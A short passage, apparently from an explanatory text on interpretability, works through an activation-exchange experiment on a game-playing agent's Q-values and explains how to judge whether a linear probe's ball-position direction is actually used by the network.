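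For perfect play, the Q-value of "up" is 0.74 in A and −0.90 in B. If the exchange lowers the value in A to 0.30, the probe's direction accounts for 0.44 of the 1.64 difference, or 27 per cent. The researcher would compare this share with the shares for random directions and for the opponent's paddle probe. If the Q-values differ greatly between A and B but the exchange has little effect, the network responds to the ball through some other encoding. If the Q-values hardly differ, the agent isn't using the ball's position in that situation, even if a probe can decode it well.
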